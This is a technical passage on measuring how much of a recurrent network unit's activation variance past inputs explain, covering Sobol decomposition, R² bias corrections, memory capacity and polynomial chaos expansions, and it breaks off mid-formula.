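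(If older inputs matter too, these terms add up to the conditional mean given the two lags instead of to $h$.) The terms $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the main effects and $h_{01}$ is the interaction. Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay put. Because of this, and because the inputs are independent, the product of any two different terms also averages to zero. Squaring the sum leaves no cross terms, and the variances add:

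$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathrm{Var}(h_0) + \mathrm{Var}(h_1) + \mathrm{Var}(h_{01}).$$

With more lags, there is still one term for every subset of lags, so a window of ten lags has 1,024 terms, including the constant. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) states the general result, which requires only independent inputs and a finite variance.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hoeffding decomposition* traces the name to a 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, in which Hoeffding studied the variance of statistics that average a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a similar theorem for integrable functions and used it to measure sensitivity. The two-factor version is older and comes from farm trials. *Sobol' indices* (2016),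 a set of conference slides, gives an example using the yields of four potato varieties under three fertilizers. The grand mean is 123. The fertilizers shift the yield by −13.0, −6.4 and +19.4, and the varieties shift it by between −17.6 and +13.3. The interaction is what remains in each of the twelve cells after subtracting the mean and these shifts. The fertilizers account for 48% of the variance, the varieties for 32% and the interaction for 20%.

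Sobol′ divides each variance by the total to get a sensitivity index. A main effect's share is a *first-order index*, and all the shares sum to 1. The closed index of a set of lags, which is $R^2_S$, adds the shares of every term that uses only lags in the set:

$$R^2_{\{0,1\}} = S_0 + S_1 + S_{01}.$$

The *total index* of a lag is the sum of the shares of all terms that include it, alone or with other lags. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) still treats first-order and total indices as the two standard measures.

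If the first-order indices sum to 1, the unit is exactly a sum of functions of single lags, and the additive form in the previous section loses nothing. If they sum to less than 1, the difference is the most that adding interactions could explain. Sobol′ gives the example of a product of eight factors, two of which vary much more than the rest. These two inputs explain 32.9% of the variance each and the other six 2.1% each, 78% in all. The interaction between the two adds 11.0%, so the two inputs and their interaction explain 76.8%. In general, an approximation that keeps all terms of up to $L$ inputs leaves unexplained exactly the shares of the terms with more than $L$ inputs.

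The variance no longer divides this way when the inputs are dependent. In the small table, the current character alone explains 36% of the variance and the previous one alone explains 31%. These add up to 67%, but the two characters together explain only 52%. The shares overlap because a space seldom follows a space, so each character carries information about the other. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) describes the need for independent inputs as a major limitation of these measures, and *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) extends the decomposition to correlated inputs. The law of total variance doesn't require independence, so R² for a chosen set of lags still has the same meaning for text.

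### Three small units

The first example is the leaky unit, $h_t = \sum_k 0.5^k x_{t-k}$, with independent inputs of ±1. Each input has variance 1, so lag $k$ contributes $0.25^k$ and the total variance is $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$. Lag 0 explains 75% of this and lag 1 explains 18.75%. Because the unit is a weighted sum, the lags don't interact, and these two together explain 93.75%. A window of the $n$ most recent inputs explains $1 - 0.25^n$ of the variance, which first exceeds 99.9% at $n = 5$.

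The next example is a unit that detects a combination of inputs. Let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the activation be 1 when the inputs at lags 0 and 1 are both 1, and 0 otherwise (a logical AND). The activation has mean 1/4 and variance 3/16. Its average is 1/2 when the current input is 1 and 0 when the current input is 0. These two averages have a variance of 1/16, so lag 0 explains a third of the total variance. By symmetry, lag 1 explains another third. The two lags together determine the activation completely, so the remaining third comes from their interaction.

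Suppose a unit computes the exclusive or (XOR) of the current and previous inputs, so its activation is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The average activation is 1/2 whether the current input is 0 or 1, and the same holds for the previous input. Neither input therefore explains any of the variance alone, although the two together explain all of it.

| Unit | Lag 0 alone | Lag 1 alone | Interaction | Both lags |
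|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky unit | 75% | 18.75% | 0% | 93.75% |
| AND | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| XOR | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Testing one lag at a time would account for most of the variance of the leaky unit, two thirds of the variance of the AND and none of the variance of the XOR. The total indices distinguish the three units, with lag 0 values of 75% for the leaky unit, two thirds for the AND and 100% for the XOR.

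These shares depend on how common the inputs are, even though the rule inside the unit stays the same. If each input of the AND is 1 with probability $p$, each lag alone explains $p/(1+p)$ and the interaction explains $(1-p)/(1+p)$. The interaction accounts for 5% at $p = 0.9$ and 98% at $p = 0.01$, because a 1 at one lag then seldom coincides with a 1 at the other. Most individual characters are rare in text, so a unit that responds to one specific pair will look like an almost pure interaction. The XOR's zeros also depend on how common the inputs are. When the inputs are 1 with probability 0.6, each lag alone explains about 4%.

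### Why a fitted table looks too good

All these figures use true averages. An analyst has to estimate the averages from a finite text, and the estimates vary from group to group by chance even if the unit does not depend on the chosen input.

Suppose that a unit is unrelated to the input and that its activations are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Sort $N$ recorded steps into $K$ groups. The average of a group with $n$ steps misses the true mean by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/n$. R² weights each group by its $n$ steps, so every group contributes $\sigma^2$ to the sum of squares between groups, whatever its size. Measuring from the sample's own mean removes one $\sigma^2$ and leaves $(K-1)\sigma^2$. The total sum of squares is $(N-1)\sigma^2$ on average, and the expected R² is

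$$E[R^2] = \frac{K-1}{N-1}.$$

The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* proves this for linear regression with normally distributed errors. A table is a special case of linear regression with one parameter per group. Giles (2013), in *more on distribution of r squared*, derives the same result from the beta distribution that R² follows under these assumptions. The result does not require normality. For any fixed set of activations that are not all equal, the average R² over all ways of shuffling them among the steps is exactly $(K-1)/(N-1)$.

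With 256 byte values and 1,000 steps, the result is 255/999, or about 0.26, so a table of averages seems to explain a quarter of the variance of an unrelated unit. The formula in *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (Soch, 2025) gives a standard deviation of only 0.02, so nearly every unrelated unit would score between 0.21 and 0.30.

The bias is much larger for pairs of bytes. A thousand steps spread evenly over the 65,536 possible pairs would form about 992 groups ($K$ counts only the groups that occur), giving an expected R² of 0.99. Nearly every group would contain a single step, whose average is its own activation, so the table would simply reproduce the data. Ten thousand steps would still give 0.93. With the 6.2 million characters of the *DeepBase* example, the bias falls to about 0.01 for pairs but is 0.84 for triples.

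Real text repeats itself, which lowers the expected R² for an unrelated unit. If 1,000 characters of ordinary prose contain 300 different pairs, it is 0.30 rather than 0.99. It climbs back towards 1 as more lags are added, because longer strings soon become unique. In-sample R² therefore rises with window length whether or not the unit has any memory, so a curve of R² against window length is weak evidence of memory unless the analyst corrects for this rise.

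The bias is smaller for a unit that does depend on the input, because less variance is left to explain by chance. It is roughly $(1-R^2)(K-1)/(N-1)$, so a unit with a true R² of 0.50 would have a measured R² of about 0.63 with 256 groups and 1,000 steps.

### Held-out R²

The plainest remedy is to score the table on text that played no part in fitting it:

$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (h_t - \hat m(x_{S,t}))^2}{\sum_t (h_t - \bar h)^2}.$$

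The sums run over the new text, $\hat m$ is the stored average and $\bar h$ is the mean activation on the new text. The value can be negative if the table predicts worse than a constant, which should happen for an unrelated unit. As the previous section showed, an average from $n$ steps adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the error, and over all groups this raises the expected error to about $\sigma^2(1 + K/N)$. With 256 groups and 1,000 steps, held-out R² is about −0.26, which is close to the in-sample value in size but opposite in sign.

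For the unit with a true R² of 0.50, the held-out R² is about 0.37. This correctly measures how well the table predicts the unit on held-out text, but it understates how strongly the unit depends on the input, since a longer text would give a better table. Shrinkage recovers part of the shortfall. If the in-sample and held-out values are close, both are near the true value. A large difference between them shows that the text is too short for the number of groups.

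If the analyst holds out random single steps, some of the chance agreement returns, because a slowly changing unit has almost the same activation at the neighboring steps, which are in the fitted set. Holding out whole documents or long stretches avoids this. The analyst must also keep the steps whose combination of inputs never occurred in the fitted text and give them a fallback prediction. Dropping them would limit the score to the common combinations, for which the table is most reliable.

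### Adjusted estimates and shuffles

When text is scarce, one can instead correct the in-sample figure:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{N-1}{N-K}.$$

This adjustment changes 0.26 to 0 and 0.63 to 0.50. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* explains that epsilon squared is another name for adjusted R², just as eta squared is another name for R².

Neuroscientists meet the same bias when they measure how much of a single neuron's firing rate depends on an experimental condition, and they usually correct it with a close relative,

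$$\omega^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between}} - (K-1)\,MSE}{SS_{\text{total}} + MSE},$$

where $SS$ stands for a sum of squares and $MSE$ is the mean squared error within groups. The numerator takes away what chance alone would contribute. *Gamma and beta bursts during working memory readout* used it because uncorrected values have a non-zero mean in small samples. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* remarks that the correction is typically small. That is fair for an experiment with three or four conditions and not for a table with 256 groups.

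No formula can give a reliable estimate when almost every group has a single step. With 992 groups and 1,000 steps, only eight degrees of freedom remain for estimating the scatter within groups. For an unrelated unit, Soch's formula implies that the adjusted figure is unbiased, with a mean of zero, but its standard deviation of about 0.5 makes it too noisy to be informative. Portone and colleagues use a version that estimates the variance separately in each group and weights the results by how common the groups are. This version allows for groups with different scatter, but it needs at least two samples in a group to estimate that group's variance.

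A permutation baseline estimates the R² expected by chance through simulation instead of a formula. The analyst shuffles the activations among the steps, recomputes R², and repeats this many times. *Risk of punishment influences discrete and coordinated encoding of reward-guided actions* used 1,000 shuffles for each neuron and set a threshold that fewer than 1% of the shuffled series crossed at any point in the time span. *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex* used 10,000 shuffles for averages over whole populations of neurons. The right way to correct the observed R² for the shuffled average $b$ is $(R^2-b)/(1-b)$, which is identical to adjusted R² when $b = (K-1)/(N-1)$. Subtracting $b$ alone overcorrects, because chance can only explain what the input leaves over. For the unit with a true R² of 0.50, subtraction gives 0.37, while the rescaling gives 0.50.

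Shuffling single steps can underestimate the bias in sequences, because it destroys their slow changes. Suppose the input and an unrelated unit both hold their values for ten steps at a time. A record of 1,000 steps then contains only 100 separate observations. With ten groups, the real bias is 9/99, or 9%, but shuffling single steps gives an estimate of 9/999, or less than 1%. Hourly weather readings also change slowly, as does a text that moves between prose and computer code. A better baseline shifts the whole record of activations along the text by a large random offset, which keeps the slow changes in both series and removes only their alignment.

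Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Testing 500 units at ten lags each gives 5,000 estimates, and a 1% threshold would pass about 50 of them by chance. Portone and colleagues show how such noise adds up, using a function with 1,000 inputs, most of them nearly irrelevant. Estimates from 1,000 samples summed to far more than the theoretical maximum of 1. They propose measuring the spread of the negative estimates, which can only be noise, and ignoring any estimate below four times that spread.

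### Groups for real-valued inputs

Dividing measurements into ranges biases R² downwards, because each range groups inputs with different conditional means and some of the explained variance is counted as scatter. Suppose a unit is proportional to one uniformly distributed measurement, so that the true R² is 1. Three equal ranges would explain 89% of the variance, and the division at the 25th and 75th percentiles that Shen and colleagues used for pollution networks would explain 84%.

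More ranges reduce this loss but leave fewer samples in each. Portone and colleagues find that where the cuts fall also matters. In one of their tests, the output depended on the square of a normally distributed input. With 100,000 samples divided equally among 50 ranges, the estimate was still clearly too low. The outermost ranges were wide, and the conditional mean changed fastest there. Ranges of equal width did better in that case, though Portone and colleagues stress that no scheme is best for all functions.

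### Value or sign?

Everything so far concerns the activation's value. The explained variance can change completely if we care only about whether the activation is positive or negative, or, for a ReLU unit, whether it is on or off.

If the leaky unit starts from zero, then after any finite number of steps the older inputs together contribute less than 1 in magnitude, while the current input contributes exactly 1. The activation therefore always has the same sign as the current input, so lag 0 explains 100% of the variance of the sign and 75% of the variance of the value.

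If the threshold is raised from 0 to 1, the activation exceeds it only when the current input is +1 and the older inputs add a positive amount. Their sum has the same sign as the input at lag 1, so "above 1" is the AND of the last two inputs. Each of these inputs explains a third of its variance, and their interaction explains the remaining third. The interaction comes entirely from the threshold, since the unit itself is a pure sum. The patterns a user finds with *LSTMVis* can likewise depend on the chosen threshold.

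A unit can have a high R² for its value but a low one for its sign. For example, suppose a unit equals 1 when the current input is 1, and either +0.1 or −0.1 when the current input is 0, with equal probability, depending on earlier inputs. If both inputs are equally common, lag 0 explains 98% of the variance of the value but only a third of the variance of the sign, because a quarter of all activations are slightly negative and lag 0 cannot separate them from the slightly positive ones. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, the difference between +0.1 and −0.1 hardly matters, so the value is the right target. The difference would matter if a later rule used only the sign.

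### Averages over units

An average R² over all units doesn't show how the explained variance is distributed among them. An average of 50% could mean that recent inputs explain half of each unit's variance, or that they explain half of the units perfectly and the rest not at all. The second network would be much easier to describe, at least in part, and a histogram of the units' R² values would distinguish it from the first.

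Units that barely vary can dominate the average R², because R² is a ratio and ignores how much a unit varies. Suppose nine of ten units stay near +1, each with a variance of 0.0001, and the current character explains 95% of that variance. The tenth unit has a variance of 0.25, of which the current character explains 10%. The average R² is 86.5%, but dividing the total explained variance by the total variance gives 10.3%. Both figures are correct, but the average weights all units equally, while the pooled figure is the share of the whole hidden state's variance that the current character explains.

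The pooled figure is also flawed, because it depends on the scale of each unit. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. The unit's own R² also stays the same, but the unit counts a hundred times as much in the pooled figure. A unit with a small variance can still be important, because large outgoing weights can amplify its effect. It is safer to list each unit's R² next to its variance.

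R² is undefined for an exactly constant unit, because it involves dividing zero by zero. For nearly constant units, held-out R² can be extremely negative. Suppose a unit's variance on the new text is one millionth and the table's predictions are off by a constant 0.01. The squared error is then about a hundred times the variance, and R² is about −100. Averaging this unit with 99 units at 0.80 gives a mean of −0.21, though the median is still 0.80.

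Another reason that units that stay constant except for rare bursts need long texts is that their activations are extremely skewed, so a few large values can dominate the estimate. Portone and colleagues simulated outputs unrelated to the input, with skewness of 6.3, 20 and 63.2, and examined how asymmetric the estimated indices were. At the lowest skewness, 1,000 samples were enough to keep the asymmetry mild, while the highest required 100,000. A unit that is on at only one step in 4,000 has a skewness of about 63, and 1,000 steps of text will usually contain no bursts.

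## Can all of a unit's variance be divided among functions of past inputs?

For the invented unit that reads "a", "b" and spaces, the last two characters explain 52% of the variance. Older characters may explain the other 48%, but adding lags to the table soon leaves too little data for each entry. Researchers in reservoir computing developed a way to account for all lags and all their interactions. A reservoir is a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only a readout, a weighted sum of the hidden units. Designers therefore want to know which functions of past inputs the readout can produce. If the inputs are independent and the unit depends only on the input history, one can divide all of its variance among these functions.

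### Reconstructing an input from the state

Jaeger introduced *memory capacity* in 2002 to measure how well a weighted sum of the hidden units can reproduce an old input. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, define it at lag $\tau$ as

$$MC_\tau = 1 - \frac{\min_w E[(x_{t-\tau} - w^\top h_t)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(x_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is the whole hidden state and both inputs and activations have mean zero. The total memory capacity is the sum over all lags, including lag 0. For independent inputs, Jaeger proved that it cannot exceed the number of units $N$.

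The capacity at each lag is an R², but it measures how well the units predict an input, whereas the R² of the previous section measures how well inputs predict a unit. The two can differ enormously. Take a network with two units and independent inputs of ±1. Unit B simply copies the current input, and unit A adds a tenth of B's previous value to the current input, so that

$$A_t = x_t + 0.1\,x_{t-1}, \qquad B_t = x_t.$$

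The weighted sum $10A_t - 10B_t$ equals $x_{t-1}$, so the memory capacity at lag 1 is 1, the highest possible value. But the input at lag 1 explains only 1% of the variance of A and none of the variance of B, so a description of these units could omit lag 1 almost entirely.

The total is even less informative for linear networks, which have no squashing function. Write the update as $h_t = A h_{t-1} + C x_t$, where $A$ is now the matrix of recurrent weights and $C$ holds the input weights. An input at lag $\tau$ contributes $A^\tau C$ times its value to the state, so for inputs of variance 1 the covariance matrix of the state is $G = \sum_j A^jC(A^jC)^\top$. The memory capacity at lag $\tau$ is then

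$$MC_\tau = (A^\tau C)^\top G^{-1} A^\tau C.$$

The sum over all lags is the trace of $G^{-1}G$, which is $N$. The proof requires $G$ to be invertible, and Ballarin and colleagues cite a theorem that it almost certainly is when the weights are drawn at random from continuous distributions. So nearly all stable linear networks of a given size have the same total, whatever their units do.

Ballarin and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, the input weights have no effect on the capacity at any single lag. Setting a unit's input weight to zero stops the current input from affecting that unit, but it usually does not change the network's memory capacity at lag 0.

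### From single inputs to all functions of the input

A weighted sum of inputs cannot describe every unit. The AND unit has a squared correlation of 1/3 with each of its two inputs, so its total memory capacity is only 2/3. The XOR unit's total memory capacity is zero. *Information processing capacity*, a broader measure from 2012, adds nonlinear functions of past inputs as targets for reconstruction.

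The targets must be uncorrelated with each other, or the same variance would count twice. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the Legendre polynomials have this property. The first two are $P_1(x) = x$ and $P_2(x) = (3x^2-1)/2$. Multiplying polynomials at different lags gives targets such as $P_2(x_t)\,P_1(x_{t-3})$, whose degree is 2 + 1 = 3. One can sort these targets by degree, to separate linear from nonlinear dependence, and by lag, to separate recent from old inputs. The capacity for a target $z$ has the same form as memory capacity,

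$$C(z) = 1 - \frac{\min_w \sum_t (z_t - w^\top h_t)^2}{\sum_t z_t^2},$$

and the degree-one targets give memory capacity itself.

*A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems* (Kubota, Takahashi and Nakajima, 2021) shows that the capacities for all targets sum to the rank of the state if the state is a function of past inputs alone. The rank is the number of linearly independent units, so a unit that is a weighted sum of others does not increase it. A single unit that varies has rank 1, so its capacities sum to 1.

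### The expansion of a single unit

The proof uses a *polynomial chaos expansion*, which writes a random quantity as a sum of uncorrelated polynomials of its random inputs. ("Chaos" is a historical name here and has nothing to do with chaotic dynamics.) For one unit with mean $\mu$,

$$h_t = \mu + \sum_i c_i z_{i,t},$$

where each target $z_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Since the targets are uncorrelated, the variance of the unit is the sum of the squared coefficients. The best way to reconstruct $z_i$ from the unit is to multiply the unit's deviation from its mean by $c_i/\mathrm{Var}(h)$, which leaves an error of $1 - c_i^2/\mathrm{Var}(h)$. Hence

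$$C(z_i) = \frac{c_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

This is also the share of the unit's variance that the term $c_i z_i$ accounts for. So for one unit and one target, predicting either from the other gives the same value, the squared correlation.

The two directions again give different results when we analyse several units together. Kubota and colleagues first convert the units' activations into uncorrelated series of equal size, then add the squared coefficients over these series. Every series counts equally, however little it contributes to the original activations. For units A and B, the series amount to $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, so half of the network's total capacity belongs to lag 1. We therefore have to expand each unit separately to find what it depends on.

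For the AND unit, let $s = 2x-1$, which turns an input of 0 or 1 into −1 or +1. With equally likely inputs, $s$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and any function of a two-valued input is a constant plus a multiple of $s$. The expansion has just four terms:

$$x_t x_{t-1} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 s_t + \tfrac14 s_{t-1} + \tfrac14 s_t s_{t-1}.$$

Each of the last three terms has a squared coefficient of 1/16, and the variance of the unit is 3/16. The current input, the previous input and their product therefore account for a third of the variance each, the same shares as the main effects and the interaction. In general, if we add up the shares of all targets that use exactly the same lags, we get the terms of the Hoeffding decomposition.

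For real-valued inputs, the expansion also shows the shape of the dependence. Suppose a ReLU unit computes $\max(0, x_t)$ and its input is uniform between −1 and 1. Lag 0 then explains all of the unit's variance. The linear term accounts for 80%, the quadratic term for 18.75%, the cubic term for none and the fourth-degree term for 0.94%. The remaining 0.31% is spread over infinitely many terms of higher degree, because no polynomial can exactly reproduce the corner at zero. An analyst who stopped at degree four would find 99.69% and might wrongly attribute the rest to older inputs.

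Symmetry can remove half of the terms. If a tanh network has no biases and its inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, all terms of even degree vanish, because reversing the sign of every past input reverses the sign of every activation. A unit's expansion then cannot include a product of two inputs, but it may include the third-degree term $P_2(x_t)\,P_1(x_{t-1})$, which is also an interaction between two lags.

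### Does the sum come out right?

Kubota and colleagues tested this division of variance on a network with a single unit, $h_t = \tanh(0.95\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$. They drove it with twelve kinds of independent random input, including uniform, Gaussian, Poisson and two-valued ones, and built polynomials suited to each. With polynomial targets up to degree eight, the capacities summed to 1 in all twelve cases. This is the most direct evidence for the claim about single units, but the unit was very simple, and they chose its weight to keep it stable.

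They then analysed NARMA10, a standard benchmark for recurrent networks. It is a one-variable system in which each new value depends on the last ten values and on the product of the current input and the input at lag 9. Its total capacity was also 1, but the division between first- and second-degree terms depended on the range of the inputs. When the inputs were symmetric around zero, only second-degree terms appeared. When they ranged from 0 to some positive maximum, first-degree terms appeared as well. This is because each positive input can be written as a constant times $1 + \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is symmetric around zero, and the product $(1+\zeta_t)(1+\zeta_{t-9})$ contains $\zeta_t$ and $\zeta_{t-9}$ as separate terms. As with the AND of rare inputs, the rule stayed the same, but changing the range of the inputs turned part of an interaction into main effects.

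With positive inputs, NARMA10 consists mainly of nine terms. Six are the single inputs at lags 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11, and three are products of inputs nine steps apart. Kubota and colleagues trained the readouts of 50-unit networks to imitate NARMA10, using linear, tanh and leaky tanh units. Strengthening the recurrent weights towards the edge of stability reduced the errors and brought the outputs closer to the right mixture of the six single inputs, but the outputs contained almost none of the three products. The total capacity of the hidden states matched their rank, but their capacity for each of those products was below 0.2. So the networks with the lowest errors had improved on only part of the task, which cannot be seen from the error alone. These results are for outputs and whole hidden states, and Kubota and colleagues do not break down the individual units of the 50-unit networks.

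The capacities do not add up to the rank when a state depends on something other than the input history. In one example from Kubota and colleagues, the state moves around a circle at a constant speed while random inputs push it inwards and outwards. Its position depends on where it started and how much time has passed, so functions of the inputs alone cannot describe it. They subtracted the regular motion and multiplied the polynomials by sines and cosines of time. The capacities then summed to 1.987, close to the rank of 2. A hidden unit that counts steps or oscillates by itself would need similar time-dependent terms.

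They also stimulated a culture of rat neurons with pulses of random strength and counted the spikes at 792 electrodes over 20,000 steps. The rank was between 724 and 792, but the total capacity never reached 3.5, even with the time-dependent terms. They suggest that the neurons also respond to unrecorded inputs, such as electrical and synaptic noise. An artificial network usually has no unrecorded inputs, so if its capacities sum to less than the rank, the likely causes are an effect of the starting state, a list of targets that stops too early, or an error in the estimates.

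### Why estimates miss the total

Many simulations of linear networks have produced totals that contradict the theorem, and researchers have designed special networks to raise these totals. Ballarin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy entirely to numerical errors, which can make the estimates too high or too low.

The upward error comes from chance agreement, which also inflates a table of averages. With standardised, uncorrelated units and a record of $T$ steps, the estimated memory capacity at lag $\tau$ is too high by about $N/(T-\tau)$. This error is small at one lag but adds up over many. For 100 units and 500 lags, a record of 1,000 steps adds about 69 to the true total of 100, and a record of 10,000 steps still adds about 5.

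Nonlinear targets make this much worse because there are many more of them. Benavoli and colleagues count 20,030,010 targets of degree ten for a window of 20 inputs. For a single unit, each unrelated target has an expected capacity of about $1/T$. With $T = 200{,}000$ steps, chance alone would add about 100 to a total that should be 1.

Analysts therefore set small capacities to zero. Kubota and colleagues shuffled each target 200 times and kept a capacity only if it exceeded the top 0.5% of the shuffled values by a factor of 1.2 to 3. A strict threshold also removes real terms, especially for a unit like the leaky one, whose older inputs each contribute a little. Capacities that sum to 1 after this filtering are weaker evidence than they seem, because the choice of factor can raise or lower the total.

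The downward error comes from inverting $G$. In a linear network, the vectors $C$, $AC$, $A^2C$ and so on describe how inputs at successive lags enter the state. For typical random weights, each new vector lies almost entirely in the span of the earlier ones, and the remainder shrinks faster than exponentially. Ballarin and colleagues show that in networks of 50 and 150 units, some eigenvalues of $G$ fall below $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Software treats these eigenvalues as zero, so the estimate omits the corresponding part of the memory. On this basis, they reject an earlier claim that sparse recurrent weights maximise memory.

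Their remedy avoids the inversion by putting the vectors side by side in a matrix and computing its singular value decomposition to get a set of perpendicular directions in the space of lags. The capacity at each lag is the squared length of that lag's projection onto these directions. The resulting curve sometimes rises with the lag, which the true capacity cannot do. In their tests, averaging over 1,000 random choices of input weights removed these rises. This averaging is valid because the input weights do not affect the true capacity. They do not prove how fast the method converges.

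The repaired estimates agree with the theorem, but the lost memory would be hard to use. In the two-unit example, recovering $x_{t-1}$ required readout weights of 10. If unit A received $10^{-8}$ of B's previous value instead of a tenth, the memory capacity at lag 1 would still be 1, but the weights would have to be 100 million, and even slight noise in the activations would swamp the result. This difficulty doesn't arise when describing single units, because the only quantity to invert is the unit's own variance, but chance agreement and the huge number of targets are still problems.

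### A kernel instead of a list of targets

In October 2026, Benavoli and colleagues proposed a way to include polynomials of every degree without listing them. A kernel is a formula that scores the similarity of two inputs. Theirs compares the input windows at two time steps, and it equals an infinite sum over all the polynomial targets in the window. Let $K$ be the matrix of these scores for all pairs of steps, and let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects any target onto the recorded activations. Then, for a long record of $n$ steps,

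$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Pi K) \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, C(z_i).$$

Without the weights $\lambda_i$, the infinite sum would diverge. For uniform inputs, a polynomial of degree $d$ at one lag has weight $\rho^d/(2d+1)$, and the weight of a product of polynomials at different lags is the product of their weights. With the chosen value $\rho = 0.95$, the weight is 0.317 for a single input, 0.181 for a second-degree polynomial of one input, 0.100 for a product of two inputs and about 0.0008 for a polynomial of degree 50 of one input.

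The result is therefore a weighted score, and it does not sum to the rank. For their network of 50 units and a window of 30 inputs, the highest possible score is 13.11, while the ordinary total can reach 50. A single unit's score is the average weight of its variance. A unit that copies an input scores 0.317, the ReLU unit above scores 0.288, and a product of two inputs scores 0.100. The score roughly measures how simple a unit is, but does not show what it depends on. All lags in the window have equal weight, and a score of 0.181 could come from a second-degree polynomial or from a suitable mixture of a single input and a product. The method can calculate the linear part separately, which resolves some of these cases.

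The computing time grows with the length of the window and the square of the number of steps. For 200,000 steps, the kernel took 280 seconds per network setting on a laptop's graphics processor. The standard method took 2,750 seconds and covered only degrees up to ten, with shorter windows at higher degrees.

To check the accuracy, Benavoli and colleagues constructed a state from three known polynomials, one of degree 50. A systematic search by the standard method would have to check 1.9 billion targets to find the degree-50 polynomial, and stopping earlier would give a total of 2 instead of 3. The true kernel score was 0.3745, while the simple estimate was 0.651 with 10,000 steps and 0.376 with 800,000. Leaving out the comparison of each step with itself removes the bias, and the resulting estimate was nearly accurate with only 10,000 steps.

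They then tested a 50-unit tanh network, making it strongly nonlinear by raising its input to the ninth power. The standard estimate of the total rose above the theoretical limit of 50 with a mild threshold, but with a stricter one it dropped to 35 at the edge of stability, where they expected it to peak. The kernel score did peak at the edge of stability, but when they halved its window to 15 inputs, it began to fall earlier, much as the standard estimate did. This supports their explanation that the standard method had cut off long lags. The peak is weaker evidence that the total was 50, because the score also rises when a fixed total shifts towards simpler functions.

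### The need for independent inputs

Dividing the variance this way relies on independent inputs, since otherwise products of polynomials at different lags may be correlated. Researchers usually ensure independence by choosing the inputs themselves. *Leveraging heterogeneity for neural computation with fading memory*, a study of simulated circuits of the cortex, used 100,000 independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because such an input has no structure, any structure in the measurements must come from the circuit.

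Measuring variance on uniformly random bytes is a sensible way to compare circuits, but it can misrepresent a network trained on text. If a unit responds to the keyword SELECT, that keyword would appear in random bytes only about once in 280 trillion positions. Random strings may also put the network into states that never occur in text, where its units behave differently. Even if the variance divides perfectly among functions of past inputs, we might learn little about what the units do when the network processes English or database queries.

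The alternative is to keep the real text and rebuild the targets. Kubota and colleagues construct polynomials for arbitrary distributions, which account for some values being more common than others but not for dependence between one step and the next. When steps depend on each other, the shares of different targets overlap, as they did for neighbouring characters.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that their kernel always uses uncorrelated functions, even if the inputs do not have the distribution it was designed for. In that case, however, the data determine the functions, which may not correspond to particular lags or degrees. The theory behind their score also assumes independent inputs.

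One can make the targets uncorrelated by taking them in a fixed order and removing from each the part that earlier ones explain. The shares then add up properly again, but they depend on the order. If each input of the leaky unit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, lags 0 and 1 together explain 97.3% of its variance. If lag 0 comes first, it explains 89.3% and lag 1 adds 8.0%. If lag 1 comes first, it explains 85.8% and lag 0 adds only 11.6%, even though the unit gives the current input twice the weight of the previous one.

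## Which lags matter most?

A lag's share of the variance can depend on the order in which we count the lags, so any ranking of the lags depends on how we score them. Common scores can rank the lags differently even for a unit that copies a single input.

### Ranking the lags of one unit

The simplest score is the R² of each lag alone. It needs one small table per lag, with at most 256 averages when the inputs are bytes, so a modest amount of text is enough for reliable estimates. But it measures only main effects, so both lags of a unit that computes XOR would score zero.

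Scoring pairs of lags solves this problem for the XOR. A window of $L$ lags contains $L(L-1)/2$ pairs, so ten lags give 45 pairs and 120 triples, and fifty give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A computer can handle this many tables, but sparse data can distort the ranking. Neighbouring characters form fewer different pairs than characters ten steps apart, because spelling restricts which letters follow each other. In-sample R² is therefore biased towards distant pairs and held-out R² towards nearby ones, even for a unit that depends on neither lag. Adjusted R² is fairer as long as most combinations occur several times. The top pair still needs a score on fresh text, because the highest of 1,225 estimates is probably too high.

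Greedy addition needs far fewer tables. The analyst starts with the lag that has the highest R² alone, then repeatedly adds whichever lag raises R² most, until no lag helps. Choosing three lags out of fifty this way takes 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 tables instead of 19,600. But like a decision tree built one question at a time, greedy addition can miss an XOR. For example, if the inputs are independent signs and a unit computes $x_t x_{t-1} + 0.3\,x_{t-5}$, the product is an XOR written with signs. Greedy addition picks lag 5 and stops at an R² of 8% because adding any other single lag doesn't help, even though lags 0 and 1 together explain the other 92%.

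One can also measure how much R² drops when a lag is removed from the whole window. For independent inputs, this drop is the lag's total index, which includes its interactions with other lags. In the example, the drop is 92% for lag 0, 92% for lag 1 and 8% for lag 5. These add up to more than 100% because the interaction counts in full for both of its lags. But this method requires a table for the whole window, and with bytes there is only enough data for two or three lags.

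Running the network again avoids the table. One replaces a single input with a random one, keeps the rest of the sequence, and records how far the unit's activation moves. If $h_t^{(k)}$ is the activation after replacing the input at lag $k$, then for independent inputs

$$\frac{E\big[(h_t - h_t^{(k)})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_t)}$$

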